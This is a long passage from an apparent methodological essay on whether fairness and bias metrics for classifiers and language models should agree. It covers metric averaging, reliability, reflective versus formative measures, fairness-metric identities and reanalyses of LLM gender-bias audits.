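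Good metrics can also agree highly. If 0.8 of each metric's variance came from the construct and 0.2 from independent error, three such metrics would also correlate with each other at 0.8 and have an alpha of 0.92, but their average would correlate with the construct at 0.96. Neither the correlation between metrics nor alpha can distinguish these metrics from those in set A.

The example also has consequences for which metric to add next. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, discuss a formula that Hogarth published in 1978 for the average of several experts' forecasts. In terms of metrics, it is

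validity of the average = average validity × √(k/[1 + (k − 1) × average inter-metric correlation]),

where validity means correlation with the construct. For a given average validity, the composite improves as the correlation between the metrics falls. Broomell and Budescu cite thirteen employees of *Time* magazine who forecast its annual advertising pages and whose forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. By Hogarth's formula, averaging all thirteen would make the forecast 26% more valid than a typical individual one, and an unlimited number of similar forecasters would raise this only to 29%.

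Hogarth concluded that a new expert who lowers the average correlation between experts can be worth more than one who is individually better. The same is true of metrics. If a researcher adds a fourth metric from set A to the first three, alpha rises from 0.92 to 0.94, and the score's correlation with the construct rises from 0.68 to 0.69. Adding a metric from set B instead lowers alpha to 0.86 but raises the score's correlation with the construct to 0.76. Even a metric that correlates with the construct at 0.45 would raise the score's correlation to 0.72 if its errors were independent of the other metrics' errors. A researcher who kept only the metrics that increase alpha would reject both of these additions.

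### When averaging helps

Averaging improves a measurement of one construct only if all the metrics reflect that construct. If two metrics perfectly measure two unrelated kinds of bias, their average correlates with each kind at 0.71, so it measures each less well than the matching metric alone. Metrics of different things can also share a broader influence. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks that correlate no better with each other than with a test of history trivia. Averaging them might produce a better measure of general performance, but there would be no reason to call it a measure of mathematical ability.

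For averaging to improve a score, the metrics' errors should be largely independent or act in opposite directions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models a personality questionnaire that mixes statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". Among almost 21,000 people, average agreement with the neuroticism statements and average agreement with their reversed versions correlated at −0.82, as they should. Among the models the correlation was +0.68, because some models tended to choose high numbers and others low numbers, whatever the statement. This tendency accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models on the five traits. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the proportion of items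 for which the trait and the tendency push the answer in opposite directions.

Reversed items can remove such an error. If a bias test contains both "Women are worse at maths than men" and "Women are as good at maths as men", a model that agrees with everything looks more biased on the first statement and less biased on the second, so the effects cancel in the average. Redesigning one of two metrics from set A so that the shared error lowers its score instead of raising it reduces their correlation to 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and alpha to zero. But their average correlates with the construct at √[0.4/(0.4 + 0.2/2)] = 0.89.

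All scores must also run in the same direction. If higher numbers mean more bias on two metrics from set B but less bias on a third, averaging cancels part of the construct too. The average of the three then correlates with the construct at 0.43 instead of 0.82, which is worse than a single metric. Reversing the third metric's scores before averaging fixes this.

The metrics also need comparable scales, because the one with the largest spread dominates a simple average. If one of two metrics from set B has ten times the standard deviation of the other, their average correlates with the construct at 0.67 instead of 0.76. Researchers can avoid this by first standardizing the scores (subtracting each metric's mean and dividing by its standard deviation).

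Finally, a very weak metric can make the average worse than the best metric alone. Suppose two standardized metrics have independent errors and correlate with the construct at 0.8 and 0.2. They correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so their sum has a variance of 2 + 2 × 0.16 = 2.32. The correlation between the sum and the construct, which is the same as for the average, is

(0.8 + 0.2)/√2.32 = 0.66.

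The average's correlation with the construct is well below the better metric's 0.8. The weaker metric would need a correlation of about 0.56 with the construct for the average to match the better metric.

Someone who does not know which metric is better may still gain from averaging, since picking one at random would give 0.5 on average. Kohli found a similar pattern among the judges. On one dataset, their majority vote was right in 72.0% of cases, against 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But the best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, and identifying them required the right answers, which researchers do not have for the amount of bias in a language model.

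### Unequal weights and latent variables

Giving weaker metrics less weight could prevent them from lowering the average's correlation with the construct. If the errors are independent, the best weight for a standardized metric is proportional to v/(1 − v²), where v is the metric's correlation with the construct. For the metrics with correlations of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 2.22 and 0.21. The weighted average has a correlation of just over 0.80, so the weak metric no longer lowers the correlation but adds almost nothing to it.

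Nobody can observe v, but a latent-variable model estimates something like it from the correlations between metrics. The simplest version assumes that one unobserved factor causes all of these correlations. Each metric has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two metrics should equal the product of their loadings. The factor score is a weighted average that gives more weight to metrics with higher loadings.

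This method fails when the metrics share an error. With three metrics from set A and one from set B, as before, a one-factor model fits the correlations perfectly. The loadings are 0.89 for each set A metric and 0.45 for the set B metric, because 0.89² is 0.8 and 0.89 × 0.45 is 0.4. But the factor is an equal mixture of the construct and the shared error. The model gives each set A metric eight times the weight of the set B metric, and the resulting score has a correlation of 0.69 with the construct, compared with 0.76 for a simple average. The best weights, which can be calculated only if the true make-up of the metrics is known, are 44% for the set B metric and 19% for each set A metric. They give a correlation of 0.78.

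A model with a second factor for the shared error could come close to these weights, but it needs more metrics and an assumption about which of them share the error. Adding another metric from set B would at least show that one factor is not enough. The one-factor model would imply a correlation of 0.2 between the two set B metrics, but their true correlation is 0.4. A researcher would need more than 80 independent language models to distinguish 0.4 from 0.2 with 95% confidence.

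With ten models, as in the study by Zayed and colleagues, even the difference between set A and set B is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.8 runs from 0.34 to 0.95, and the interval around 0.4 runs from −0.31 to 0.82. A formula that Sijtsma and Pfadt quote implies that estimates of alpha would also be too low, averaging 0.57 with ten models when the true alpha is 0.67.

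Errors in the loadings can be larger. With three metrics, the square of metric 1's loading equals its correlation with metric 2 times its correlation with metric 3, divided by the correlation between metrics 2 and 3. In set B this is 0.4 × 0.4/0.4 = 0.4. On a panel of ten, chance could easily change the three correlations to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The squared loading would then be 0.6 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.8, which is impossible because it would mean that the factor explains 180% of the metric's variance.

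More refined measures of reliability do not avoid the problem. According to *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP*, McDonald's omega, a popular alternative to alpha, approximates reliability only if the one-factor model is acceptable. Another alternative, the greatest lower bound, needs more than 1,000 observations. Sijtsma and Pfadt suggest that 500 may be just enough for several methods. Better weights may not help much either. Kohli weighted the judges by their accuracy and also tried a standard method for estimating their error rates. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

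On a small panel, equal weights for standardized metrics are therefore usually safer, because they don't require estimating the loadings. Choosing metrics that are likely to have different errors can help more than adjusting the weights. Replacing one of the three set A metrics with one from set B raises the simple average's correlation with the construct from 0.68 to 0.76. Ten models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely enough to guide this choice, so it has to be based on how the metrics work, such as whether they use the same scorer.

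## Should different definitions of fairness agree at all?

The case for averaging assumes that every metric is an imperfect measurement of the same construct. Some well-established scores do not work this way, such as the Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to describe a newborn's condition. They give breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour 0 to 2 points each and add up the points. Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt (2022), in *Should indicators be correlated?*, point out that the score is equally useful whether or not its five parts correlate.

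A high correlation between the five Apgar signs would not validate the score either. A shortage of oxygen might affect all five and make them correlate, but someone would still have to show that these are the right signs to check. If fairness metrics resemble the Apgar signs, how strongly they correlate is not evidence for or against combining them into one score.

### Reflective and formative measures

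Reflective measures should correlate because they are effects of one underlying property, whereas formative measures are parts that make up a property and need not correlate. Scores on tests of reasoning and memory are reflective if general intelligence influences both. Socioeconomic status is the usual example of a property with formative measures. As Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008) explain in *Formative and Reflective Models*, finishing a degree raises a person's status even if their job, income and neighbourhood stay the same. A promotion also raises their status without changing their education.

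The sociologist H. M. Blalock described this distinction in the 1960s. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, collect three ways to decide which kind a measure is:

- Imagine a change. If a change in the construct should change all the measures, they are reflective. If a change in one measure should change the construct, that measure is formative.
- Imagine dropping a measure. Equally good reflective measures are interchangeable, so losing one costs only some precision. But if a researcher measures social interaction by the time people spend with friends, family, strangers and coworkers, leaving out coworkers changes what the total means.
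- Ask whether the measures ought to correlate. Reflective measures of the same property should, while for formative measures any pattern is possible.

All three are thought experiments, and Bollen and Bauldry stress that no statistical test can settle the matter. Stenner and colleagues describe a study of 490 people on parole that used nine items, including a high school diploma, few earlier convictions and plans to live with a spouse or children. The items fitted a statistical model for reflective measures fairly well, and the researchers interpreted them as measuring an "ability" to complete parole. But a diploma and plans to live with family are more plausibly causes of success on parole than effects of an inner ability.

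Treating formative measures as reflective can remove important parts of a score. Blotenberg and colleagues cite a questionnaire on living with asthma, whose developers chose items both by patients' opinions and by the usual statistics, which favour items that correlate with the rest. Both methods selected the same 20 items, but the statistics alone would have excluded several others that mattered a great deal to patients.

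Edwards (2011) rejects formative measurement altogether, arguing in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* that it depends on ideas about constructs, measures and causes that are difficult to defend. It is odd to say that a baby's heart rate causes its Apgar score in the way that a virus causes a fever. Bollen and Bauldry avoid part of this problem by separating two cases. In one, the measures influence a property that exists apart from them, as losing a job influences stress. In the other, the researcher adds up chosen quantities with chosen weights, and the total is a convenient summary. A composite score of the second kind can be useful without any claim about causes, but its meaning comes entirely from the choice of parts and weights.

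### Which kind are fairness metrics?

Whether fairness metrics should agree depends on what they are meant to measure. Suppose a hiring tool deducts points from applications by women, and a researcher wants to measure the size of this penalty. A larger penalty should reduce the share of women the tool accepts, among both qualified and unqualified applicants, so the overall selection-rate gap and the gap within each group should all grow. Because the penalty affects all three gaps, they are reflective measures of it. If they failed to move together across a varied panel of tools, something would be wrong with at least one of them.

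Now suppose the researcher wants to measure how unfair the tool's decisions are overall. If the tool starts accepting more unqualified men and nothing else changes, its treatment of qualified applicants stays the same, yet many people would call its decisions less fair. Here the gaps are separate parts of the construct, so leaving one out would change what the score covers. The same gaps are therefore reflective measures of a penalty but formative measures of overall unfairness.

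A label such as "gender bias" can name either a reflective or a formative construct, so it is easy to switch between them when arguing for combining metrics. Zayed and colleagues expect metrics of the same bias to correlate, which treats the metrics as reflective. Someone who wants a composite score to cover many kinds of unfairness is treating the metrics as formative, and so cannot use their correlation as evidence that each one is accurate.

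### Correct metrics that disagree

Classifier metrics are a good test case because the relations between them are matters of arithmetic. For each group of applicants, let TP be the number of qualified people the tool accepts, FN the number of qualified people it rejects, FP the number of unqualified people it accepts and TN the number of unqualified people it rejects. These four counts, the cells of a table known as the confusion matrix, give four rates:

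- selection rate = (TP + FP)/(TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all applicants the tool accepts
- true-positive rate, TPR = TP/(TP + FN), the share of qualified applicants it accepts
- false-positive rate, FPR = FP/(FP + TN), the share of unqualified applicants it accepts
- precision, PPV = TP/(TP + FP), the share of accepted applicants who are qualified

The gap for each rate is group A's value minus group B's. The four gaps correspond to different ideas of equal treatment, and Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why a tool usually cannot satisfy all of them.

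Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its applicants who are qualified. With N applicants, the tool accepts TP = TPR × pN qualified people. For each of them it accepts (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, by the definition of precision. Dividing the number of accepted unqualified people by the total number of unqualified people, (1 − p)N, gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Suppose the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, and the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a true-positive rate of 0.7 in both. The false-positive rates are then

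- Group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.7 = 0.175
- Group B: (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.7 = 0.044

A tool can have equal precision and equal true-positive rates for two groups and still be four times as likely to accept an unqualified applicant from group A as one from group B. When base rates differ, equal precision and equal true-positive rates make the false-positive rates unequal, unless the tool accepts no unqualified applicants or no qualified ones. The metrics can therefore disagree even when all of them are correct, and a larger test set would not remove the disagreement.

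The controversy over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, followed this pattern. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recount that the tool's designers aimed for equal precision. A later study found that it wrongly flagged African American defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly flagged white defendants as low risk more often.

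The identity concerns the size of the gaps in a single tool. An example with four tools shows how it can affect a correlation. Each tool assesses 2,000 applicants from each group, with the same base rates as before. In group A, every tool accepts 700 of the 1,000 qualified applicants and 175 of the 1,000 unqualified ones. In group B, every tool accepts 280 of the 400 qualified applicants, but the tools differ in how many of the 1,600 unqualified ones they accept. The gaps below are in percentage points.

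| Tool | Unqualified people accepted from B | True-positive gap | Precision gap | False-positive gap | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 13.1 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 140 | 0 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 210 | 0 | 22.9 | 4.4 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 280 | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 15.8 |

Tool 1 is the example from the identity. Across the four tools, the precision gap and the false-positive gap have a Spearman correlation of −1. A researcher who judged the metrics' accuracy by whether they agree would have to reject at least one of them, although both are exact.

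Tool 4 satisfies equalized odds, since its true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in both groups, but it still has a selection-rate gap of 15.8 points. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are equal across groups, the gap between the selection rates is therefore

(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR − FPR),

which here is 0.3 × 0.525. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the tool accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often. Among tools that satisfy equalized odds, those that are better at telling qualified from unqualified applicants have larger selection-rate gaps. On a panel of such tools, the selection-rate gap would rank the models by their ability.

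Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications. Of 6,000 applicants with long experience in the housing market, 2,000 would repay on time, compared with 200 of 2,000 newcomers. In both groups, the bank's classifier accepts 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. The selection-rate, true-positive and false-positive gaps are all zero, so the classifier is fair by all three metrics, even though its selections are no better than a lottery. Many legal and professional frameworks rely on selection rates because they can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues advise checking whether base rates differ before relying on them.

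Base rates also depend on who decides what counts as "qualified" or "reoffended". If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the recorded base rates differ even when both groups behave the same way. The conflict between the metrics then comes partly from the labels.

### Metrics that agree by construction

In the table of four tools, the false-positive gap and the selection-rate gap have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1. Both gaps differ between tools only because the tools accept different numbers of unqualified people from group B, and both formulas include that number. Their agreement is therefore not evidence about unfairness, as with the overlapping definitions described earlier.

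Classifier metrics often overlap in this way. For example, the average odds difference is the mean of the true-positive gap and the false-positive gap. If these two gaps vary equally but are uncorrelated across a panel, their average still correlates with each at 0.71, as in the earlier example of two unrelated kinds of bias. If half the applicants in each group are qualified, the average odds difference also equals the selection-rate gap for every model.

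*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods of reducing bias on 32 prediction tasks and recorded how each method changed several metrics. Across the 256 cases, changes in the selection-rate gap, the true-positive gap and the average odds difference were all positively correlated. The study presents this match with earlier findings as confirmation that its correlation analysis is reliable. But some positive correlation was to be expected because the metrics' formulas overlap, whatever the methods did to fairness. To find out how much, a researcher could shuffle the false-positive gaps among the 256 cases, recompute the average odds difference, and correlate it with the true-positive gap again. Shuffling removes any real connection between the two gaps but keeps the overlap in the formulas, so only a correlation above the shuffled one would need another explanation.

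Sign conventions can also create artificial disagreement between metrics. A tool that accepts 70% of qualified applicants rejects the other 30%, so the gap between groups in false-negative rates is always the gap in true-positive rates with its sign reversed. The two gaps therefore have a correlation of −1, even though closing one also closes the other.

The disagreement reported in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) may come from ranking accuracy from low to high like the error rates, even though high accuracy means good performance. Alsayed proposed a Fairness Disagreement Index, which compares the values and rankings that different metrics give to the same groups, and applied it to a face-recognition model. Zero means perfect agreement, and he interpreted his results of 1.10 to 1.14 as substantial disagreement. But at the threshold for which he lists the groups' results,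 accuracy falls steadily from group A to group D while both error rates rise, so all three metrics put the groups in the same order from best to worst. His formula gives 0.91 for these figures if it ranks accuracy like the error rates, and 0.02 if it first reverses accuracy so that high values mean poor performance. The groups were also arbitrary, since he formed them from the first letters of people's names.

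### Sorting metrics into groups

Two studies from 2021 used correlations to reduce long lists of classifier metrics to short ones. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) took 26 metrics from an IBM software toolkit and seven datasets, including COMPAS records, census incomes, German credit ratings and Titanic passengers. On each dataset they trained an ordinary logistic regression and two versions designed to reduce bias. They repeated the training 25 times with different splits of the data, calculated Spearman correlations between the metrics, and merged the most similar metrics step by step.

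Majumder and colleagues grouped fairness metrics into seven clusters. The largest had eight metrics, including the gaps in selection rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate. The researchers advise practitioners to decide which type of fairness matters, find its cluster, and test one metric from it.

Metrics in the same cluster sometimes gave different verdicts. The toolkit counts a model as fair by a metric if the metric is within 0.1 of an ideal value of 0, or between 0.8 and 1.2 if the ideal is 1. On the census data, the ordinary model was unfair by its selection-rate and true-positive gaps but fair by its false-positive gap. The conflict was sharper between the generalized entropy index, which measures how unevenly a classifier's mistakes affect individuals, and the coefficient of variation, which is twice the square root of that index. One rises whenever the other does, so their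 rank correlation is exactly 1. Yet on five of the seven datasets, the index counted as fair and the coefficient as unfair. For the heart-disease data, the median index was 0.091 and the median coefficient was 0.602, on either side of the 0.1 threshold.

The clusters are loose. Majumder and colleagues ignored the sign of each correlation. This sensibly groups the true-positive and false-negative gaps together, but it could also group metrics that conflict. They stopped merging at a dissimilarity of 0.57, so two sets of metrics could join with an average absolute correlation of only 0.43. At that level, one metric accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in another's ranks. They acknowledge that other classifiers or another stopping point might produce different clusters, and suggest that when metrics within a cluster give mixed results, practitioners should test one metric from each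 side.

Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021), in *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, addressed the shortage of data points by training many classifiers. Their method divides the training data into four parts by group and correct label, then trains each classifier on a mixture of the parts in random proportions. A classifier trained mostly on one group tends to do worse on the other, so random mixtures produce a wide range of gaps between the groups. They discarded classifiers with accuracy below 50%, correlated 16 metrics across 1,000 sampled classifiers, repeated this 30 times and averaged the results.

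The method chooses representatives by picking a metric at random, grouping it with every metric that correlates with it above a threshold (0.5 in the main examples), and repeating this with the metrics that remain. It runs several times and keeps the smallest set. Anahideh and colleagues tested it with five types of classifier on four datasets, and the results varied by classifier and dataset. The correlations were generally lower for neural networks than for simpler models, so neural networks needed more representatives.

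These correlations come from thousands of classifiers, so their random errors are much smaller than those of correlations from ten language models. But the classifiers in each sample share a type and a dataset and differ mainly in the mixture of their training data, so the correlations describe how the metrics respond to that mixture. The same metrics might be more or less strongly correlated if the unfairness had another source, such as a postcode that stands in for race.

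Anahideh and colleagues argue that reducing unfairness on a representative metric reduces it on the others in its group, in proportion to their correlations. That follows only if the metrics vary on the same scale and the repair changes models in the same way as the sampling did. In their experiments, repairs aimed at one metric often improved other metrics in the same group. On the German credit data, however, a repair aimed at equalized odds made the precision gap worse, although the two had a correlation of 0.02, which predicts no effect. Anahideh and colleagues also warn that reducing the true-positive gap will worsen the false-negative gap. This cannot happen, because the two gaps are the same quantity with opposite signs.

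### Redundancy or corroboration

Both studies treat a high correlation between metrics as a sign of redundancy and keep one metric from each group, while people who argue for combining metrics treat the same correlation as corroboration and keep them all. Which interpretation is right depends on why the metrics correlate and what the score is for.

When the correlation between two metrics follows from their formulas, it indicates redundancy. For example, the true-positive and false-negative gaps contain the same information and the same errors, so averaging them after matching their signs leaves the error unchanged. Including both in a formative score is harmful because it gives double weight to the treatment of qualified applicants.

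Health researchers who build formative scores therefore look for low correlations. *The validity of the diabetes self-management questionnaire (DSMQ) in Hungarian patients* warns that routine use of Cronbach's alpha on such a score can lead researchers to drop suitable items and wrongly judge the score unreliable. *Construction and Preliminary Validation of a Multidimensional Physical Health Assessment System*, a study of preschool children in China, presents the weak correlations between its indicators as a strength. Only body mass index and a category for overweight were strongly correlated (−0.80), because the index defines the category. Of the remaining 78 pairs, 74 had correlations between −0.30 and 0.30.

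Agreement between metrics is corroboration when the metrics are reflective and could easily have disagreed. Suppose two teams test the same hiring tools on different applicants, use different experts to decide who is qualified, and each calculate the true-positive gap. Their results are not mathematically required to agree. If the gaps correlate at 0.9 across many unrelated tools, they are unlikely to come from one team's choice of applicants or experts. Averaging the results can then cancel some of each team's errors, a benefit that would be lost if one set were discarded as redundant.

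A correlation can also serve both purposes in turn. While it is uncertain whether a quick test works, its agreement with a slower, independent test is evidence that it does. After several such comparisons have succeeded, a company could reasonably stop using the slower test. It would be a mistake to drop that test before anyone knew which of the two was accurate.

The results of Anahideh and colleagues suggest that metrics that are redundant on one panel may diverge on the next. If a hiring company monitors only the selection-rate gap because the false-positive gap has always moved with it, the company would not notice if a new tool broke that pattern. The loss might be small for a reflective score, but with a formative score the company would have stopped checking a kind of unfairness that it had decided to count.

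The choice of measures in a formative score needs its own justification. Blotenberg and colleagues recommend defining what the score should cover, involving the people it affects, and selecting measures that represent every relevant aspect. They also say that comparisons are fair only if everyone is assessed on the same measures. Until 2021, the American star rating for hospitals compared hospitals on different numbers and types of measures, and those that reported more measures were less likely to receive five stars. Leaderboards would have the same problem if they averaged whichever fairness metrics each developer chose to report.

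## Do measures of the same bias agree in practice?

Researchers who compared metrics of the same bias in a language model, such as stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, have mostly found weak agreement. This is more surprising than a conflict between selection rates and error rates, which describe different parts of a classifier's behaviour. The cause is hard to identify because many of the metrics are so unreliable that they would disagree even if they measured the same thing.

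Delobelle and colleagues found early on that measures of the same bias can disagree in models such as BERT. They inserted words into short templates such as "This is the …" and calculated bias scores for 20 random sets of occupations. The templates carry almost no meaning, so they should all have ranked the 20 sets similarly. But many of the correlations between their scores were very weak, and scores from "There is the …" correlated slightly negatively with scores from "The … is there." Every template used the same sets, so chance differences between the sets cannot explain this. Scores also depended on the type of embedding used to represent each word. The team also compared whole metrics, but on only five models, so those correlations are very uncertain.

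### Ten metrics of occupational gender bias

The gender-bias audit by Guey and colleagues is a larger comparison. They rebuilt all ten of its metrics, which need only a model's text output, and used 268 test items about 40 occupations, with 12 to 40 items per metric. All scores are on a common scale, where positive scores favour men or the stereotype and negative scores favour women. In the table below, "average size" is the average of the models' scores ignoring their signs, and "average direction" is the average with signs included.

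| Metric | What the model has to do | Average size | Average direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | describe an invented person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | choose between two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | agree or disagree with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | link a pronoun to one of two workers | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
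| OpinionQA | answer survey questions about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | write a reference for someone | 0.14 | −0.04 | negative |
| BOLD | continue a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | negative |
| Discrim-Eval | make yes-or-no decisions about named people | 0.04 | 0.00 | negative |
| BBQ | answer questions that lack the necessary information | near 0 | – | negative |
| BiasAsker | compare two groups | near 0 | – | 0.39 |

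Guey and colleagues conclude that the first eight metrics detect bias, because the confidence interval for each average absolute score excludes zero. This is weak evidence, because random error gives even an unbiased model scores slightly above or below zero, and the average of their absolute values is always positive. The direction of the scores is better evidence. When the team resampled the test items, the average direction stayed the same in at least 95% of samples for five metrics: Marked Personas, Hiring, BiasLab, WinoBias and OpinionQA. It stayed the same in 90% of samples for BOLD, but BOLD's average is tiny. For Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval, it stayed the same in only 52% and 51% of samples, about what chance would produce, so these two metrics provide little evidence of a consistent bias.

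BBQ and BiasAsker hardly distinguished the models, because nearly all of them gave neutral answers. On BiasAsker, the median model said that the two groups were equal 98% of the time. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three closed models, which showed almost no bias on BBQ-style questions, even when the questions only hinted at a person's group. But with such hints, the accuracy of eight open-weight models on ambiguous questions fell to between 0.17 and 0.40.

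To estimate reliability, Guey and colleagues split each metric's items into two halves, correlated the models' scores on the halves, and used the Spearman-Brown formula to adjust the correlation to the full number of items. A negative value means that the two halves tended to rank the models in opposite orders. WinoBias and Hiring had the highest reliability, at 0.57 and 0.56. BiasAsker's 0.39 comes almost entirely from Gemini 3 Flash, which gave the neutral answer only 45% of the time. All of these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Hiring, which has just 12 items, runs from −0.54 to 0.97.

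The team ranked the models by the size of their bias on each of the first eight metrics. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer the Hiring questions, which left nine models. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the rankings, was 0.07. Random rankings would give about 0.12 on average and exceed 0.23 only 5% of the time, so the agreement is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.83). Leaving out BiasLab, which the team developed, raised W only to 0.08.

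### Different constructs or too much noise?

The metrics may disagree because they measure different constructs, or because they measure one construct with too much random error. To decide between these explanations, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B. On this more varied panel, reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between the metrics remained low. W was 0.13 on all sixteen models and 0.11 on the six weaker ones alone, and neither value was significant. The team cautiously infers that the metrics measure different constructs.

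The original test, however, could hardly have detected agreement. By the attenuation formula, eight metrics of exactly the same construct with the reliabilities in the table should correlate at only about 0.10 on average, if negative reliabilities count as zero. Without ties, Kendall's W for m metrics is

W = [1 + (m − 1) × average Spearman correlation]/m,

so its expected value here is (1 + 7 × 0.10)/8, or about 0.21. That is below the significance threshold of 0.23. Metrics this unreliable would probably fail the test more often than not, even if they all measured the same construct.

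The comparison with weaker models has the same problem, because the team did not run WinoBias and Hiring, the two most reliable metrics, on those models. For the other six metrics, the expected W on sixteen models would be about 0.21 if BOLD stayed unreliable, or 0.26 if its reliability rose to 0.2. Random rankings would average 0.17, and significance would require roughly 0.27. Guey and colleagues also point out that only two of the six metrics gave the weaker models higher bias scores as a group. But six coin tosses produce two heads or fewer about a third of the time, and nobody knows whether the weaker models are more biased.

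Guey and colleagues also argue that the metrics disagree systematically. Models tend to favour women when they have to choose a candidate or take a position on mirrored statements, but their free descriptions, reading of pronouns and survey answers lean towards the male stereotype. The team argues that pure noise would not produce this split by format.

That is good evidence that the format affects the direction of the bias, but it does not explain why the rankings differ. Adding 0.7 to every model's Hiring score would reverse the metric's average direction but keep the models in the same order from most female-favouring to most male-favouring. It would change their order by size of bias, which the main analysis used. Mistral Large has the most male-stereotypical WinoBias score (0.83) and a balanced Hiring score (0.00), while Qwen3-235B has a low WinoBias score (0.18) and the most female-favouring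 Hiring score (−0.83). Mistral leans further towards men than Qwen on both metrics, yet it looks more biased than Qwen on WinoBias and less biased on Hiring.

The published scores show how much this matters for the three most reliable of the eight metrics:

| Pair of metrics | Spearman correlation, signed scores | Correlation expected for one construct | Spearman correlation, size only |
|---|---|---|---|
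| WinoBias and Hiring | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.61 |
| WinoBias and Marked Personas | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Hiring and Marked Personas | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.57 |

When the scores keep their signs, the three metrics agree about as well as their reliabilities allow. This could easily be luck, because there are only nine models and the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.54 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Still, the agreement fits a simple explanation in which models differ in their general lean towards men or women, and each format shifts all models' scores in one direction.

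As a check, Guey and colleagues also ranked the models by signed scores on all eight metrics. W rose to 0.21 (p = 0.09), the value expected for a single construct with these reliabilities, though chance could also produce it. They discount this result because, they argue, metrics with a common tilt can appear to agree. But a tilt that affects all models equally cannot raise W. W rises only if the same models lean further towards men than others do on several metrics. That would be agreement about which models favour men most, but not about which treat men and women most equally.

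Besides using few items, Guey and colleagues risked errors by rebuilding ten metrics. They have not yet checked their versions against the original code, and they replaced the classifiers in some metrics with word lists. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested how much a coding mistake can change the results. Models in that study scored 0.536 on average on English stereotype items, where 0.5 means no preference. Two easily made errors in labelling the answers lowered the average to 0.49, so the models appeared to prefer the opposite of the stereotypes.

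### What a signed average hides

When metrics show bias in opposite directions, their scores partly or wholly cancel in an average. Kimi K2's scores on the eight metrics range from −0.66 on Hiring to 0.50 on Marked Personas. Their average is −0.01, which looks almost perfectly fair, but their average size, ignoring sign, is 0.25. DeepSeek V3.2 looks like the worst of the nine models by signed average (0.14, the highest) but one of the better ones by average size (0.24, the third lowest).

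Guey and colleagues compared American and Chinese models using signed averages, which were 0.03 for the American models and 0.02 for the Chinese ones. The team considers these equivalent because the difference is reliably smaller than 0.1, though they would not count as equivalent under a stricter limit of 0.08. The team warns that this comparison covers only the direction of bias, not its size. The average size is about 0.24 for the American models and 0.25 for the Chinese ones, so neither group is close to unbiased.

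### Socioeconomic status, age and refusals

The team repeated the study for two other biases, using 124 items for each and the eight metrics that do not depend on gendered words. On socioeconomic status, the six metrics that still varied between models did not agree (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). Results also differed even more sharply between formats. Models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 Hiring decisions, but their descriptions of invented people leaned mildly towards the usual class stereotypes (+0.30). Because almost all the Hiring decisions were the same, that metric cannot distinguish models well, so this contrast is weak evidence that the rankings conflict.

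On age, the metrics did agree better than chance (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). Guey and colleagues do not rely on this result. Only seven models had scores on every metric, and in 31% of resampled panels W fell within the range expected from chance. The p-value rises to 0.054 without BBQ and BiasAsker, the two metrics on which models gave neutral answers about gender, and to 0.14 without BiasAsker and OpinionQA, which barely varied on age. The first check is not very convincing, because BBQ scores varied a great deal on age and dropping a useful metric also weakens the test. The second is better justified. Together, the two checks make the result uncertain but do not refute it.

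Two of the three missing models are absent because they refused to choose between candidates of different ages. Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly refused 83% of these questions and avoided a choice in the rest, but it refused only 8% of the questions about class. Excluding a model for this is awkward, because refusing to choose a candidate by age may be the right response. But counting refusals as zero bias would reward a model for not answering. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting the refusal rate separately, next to the bias score.

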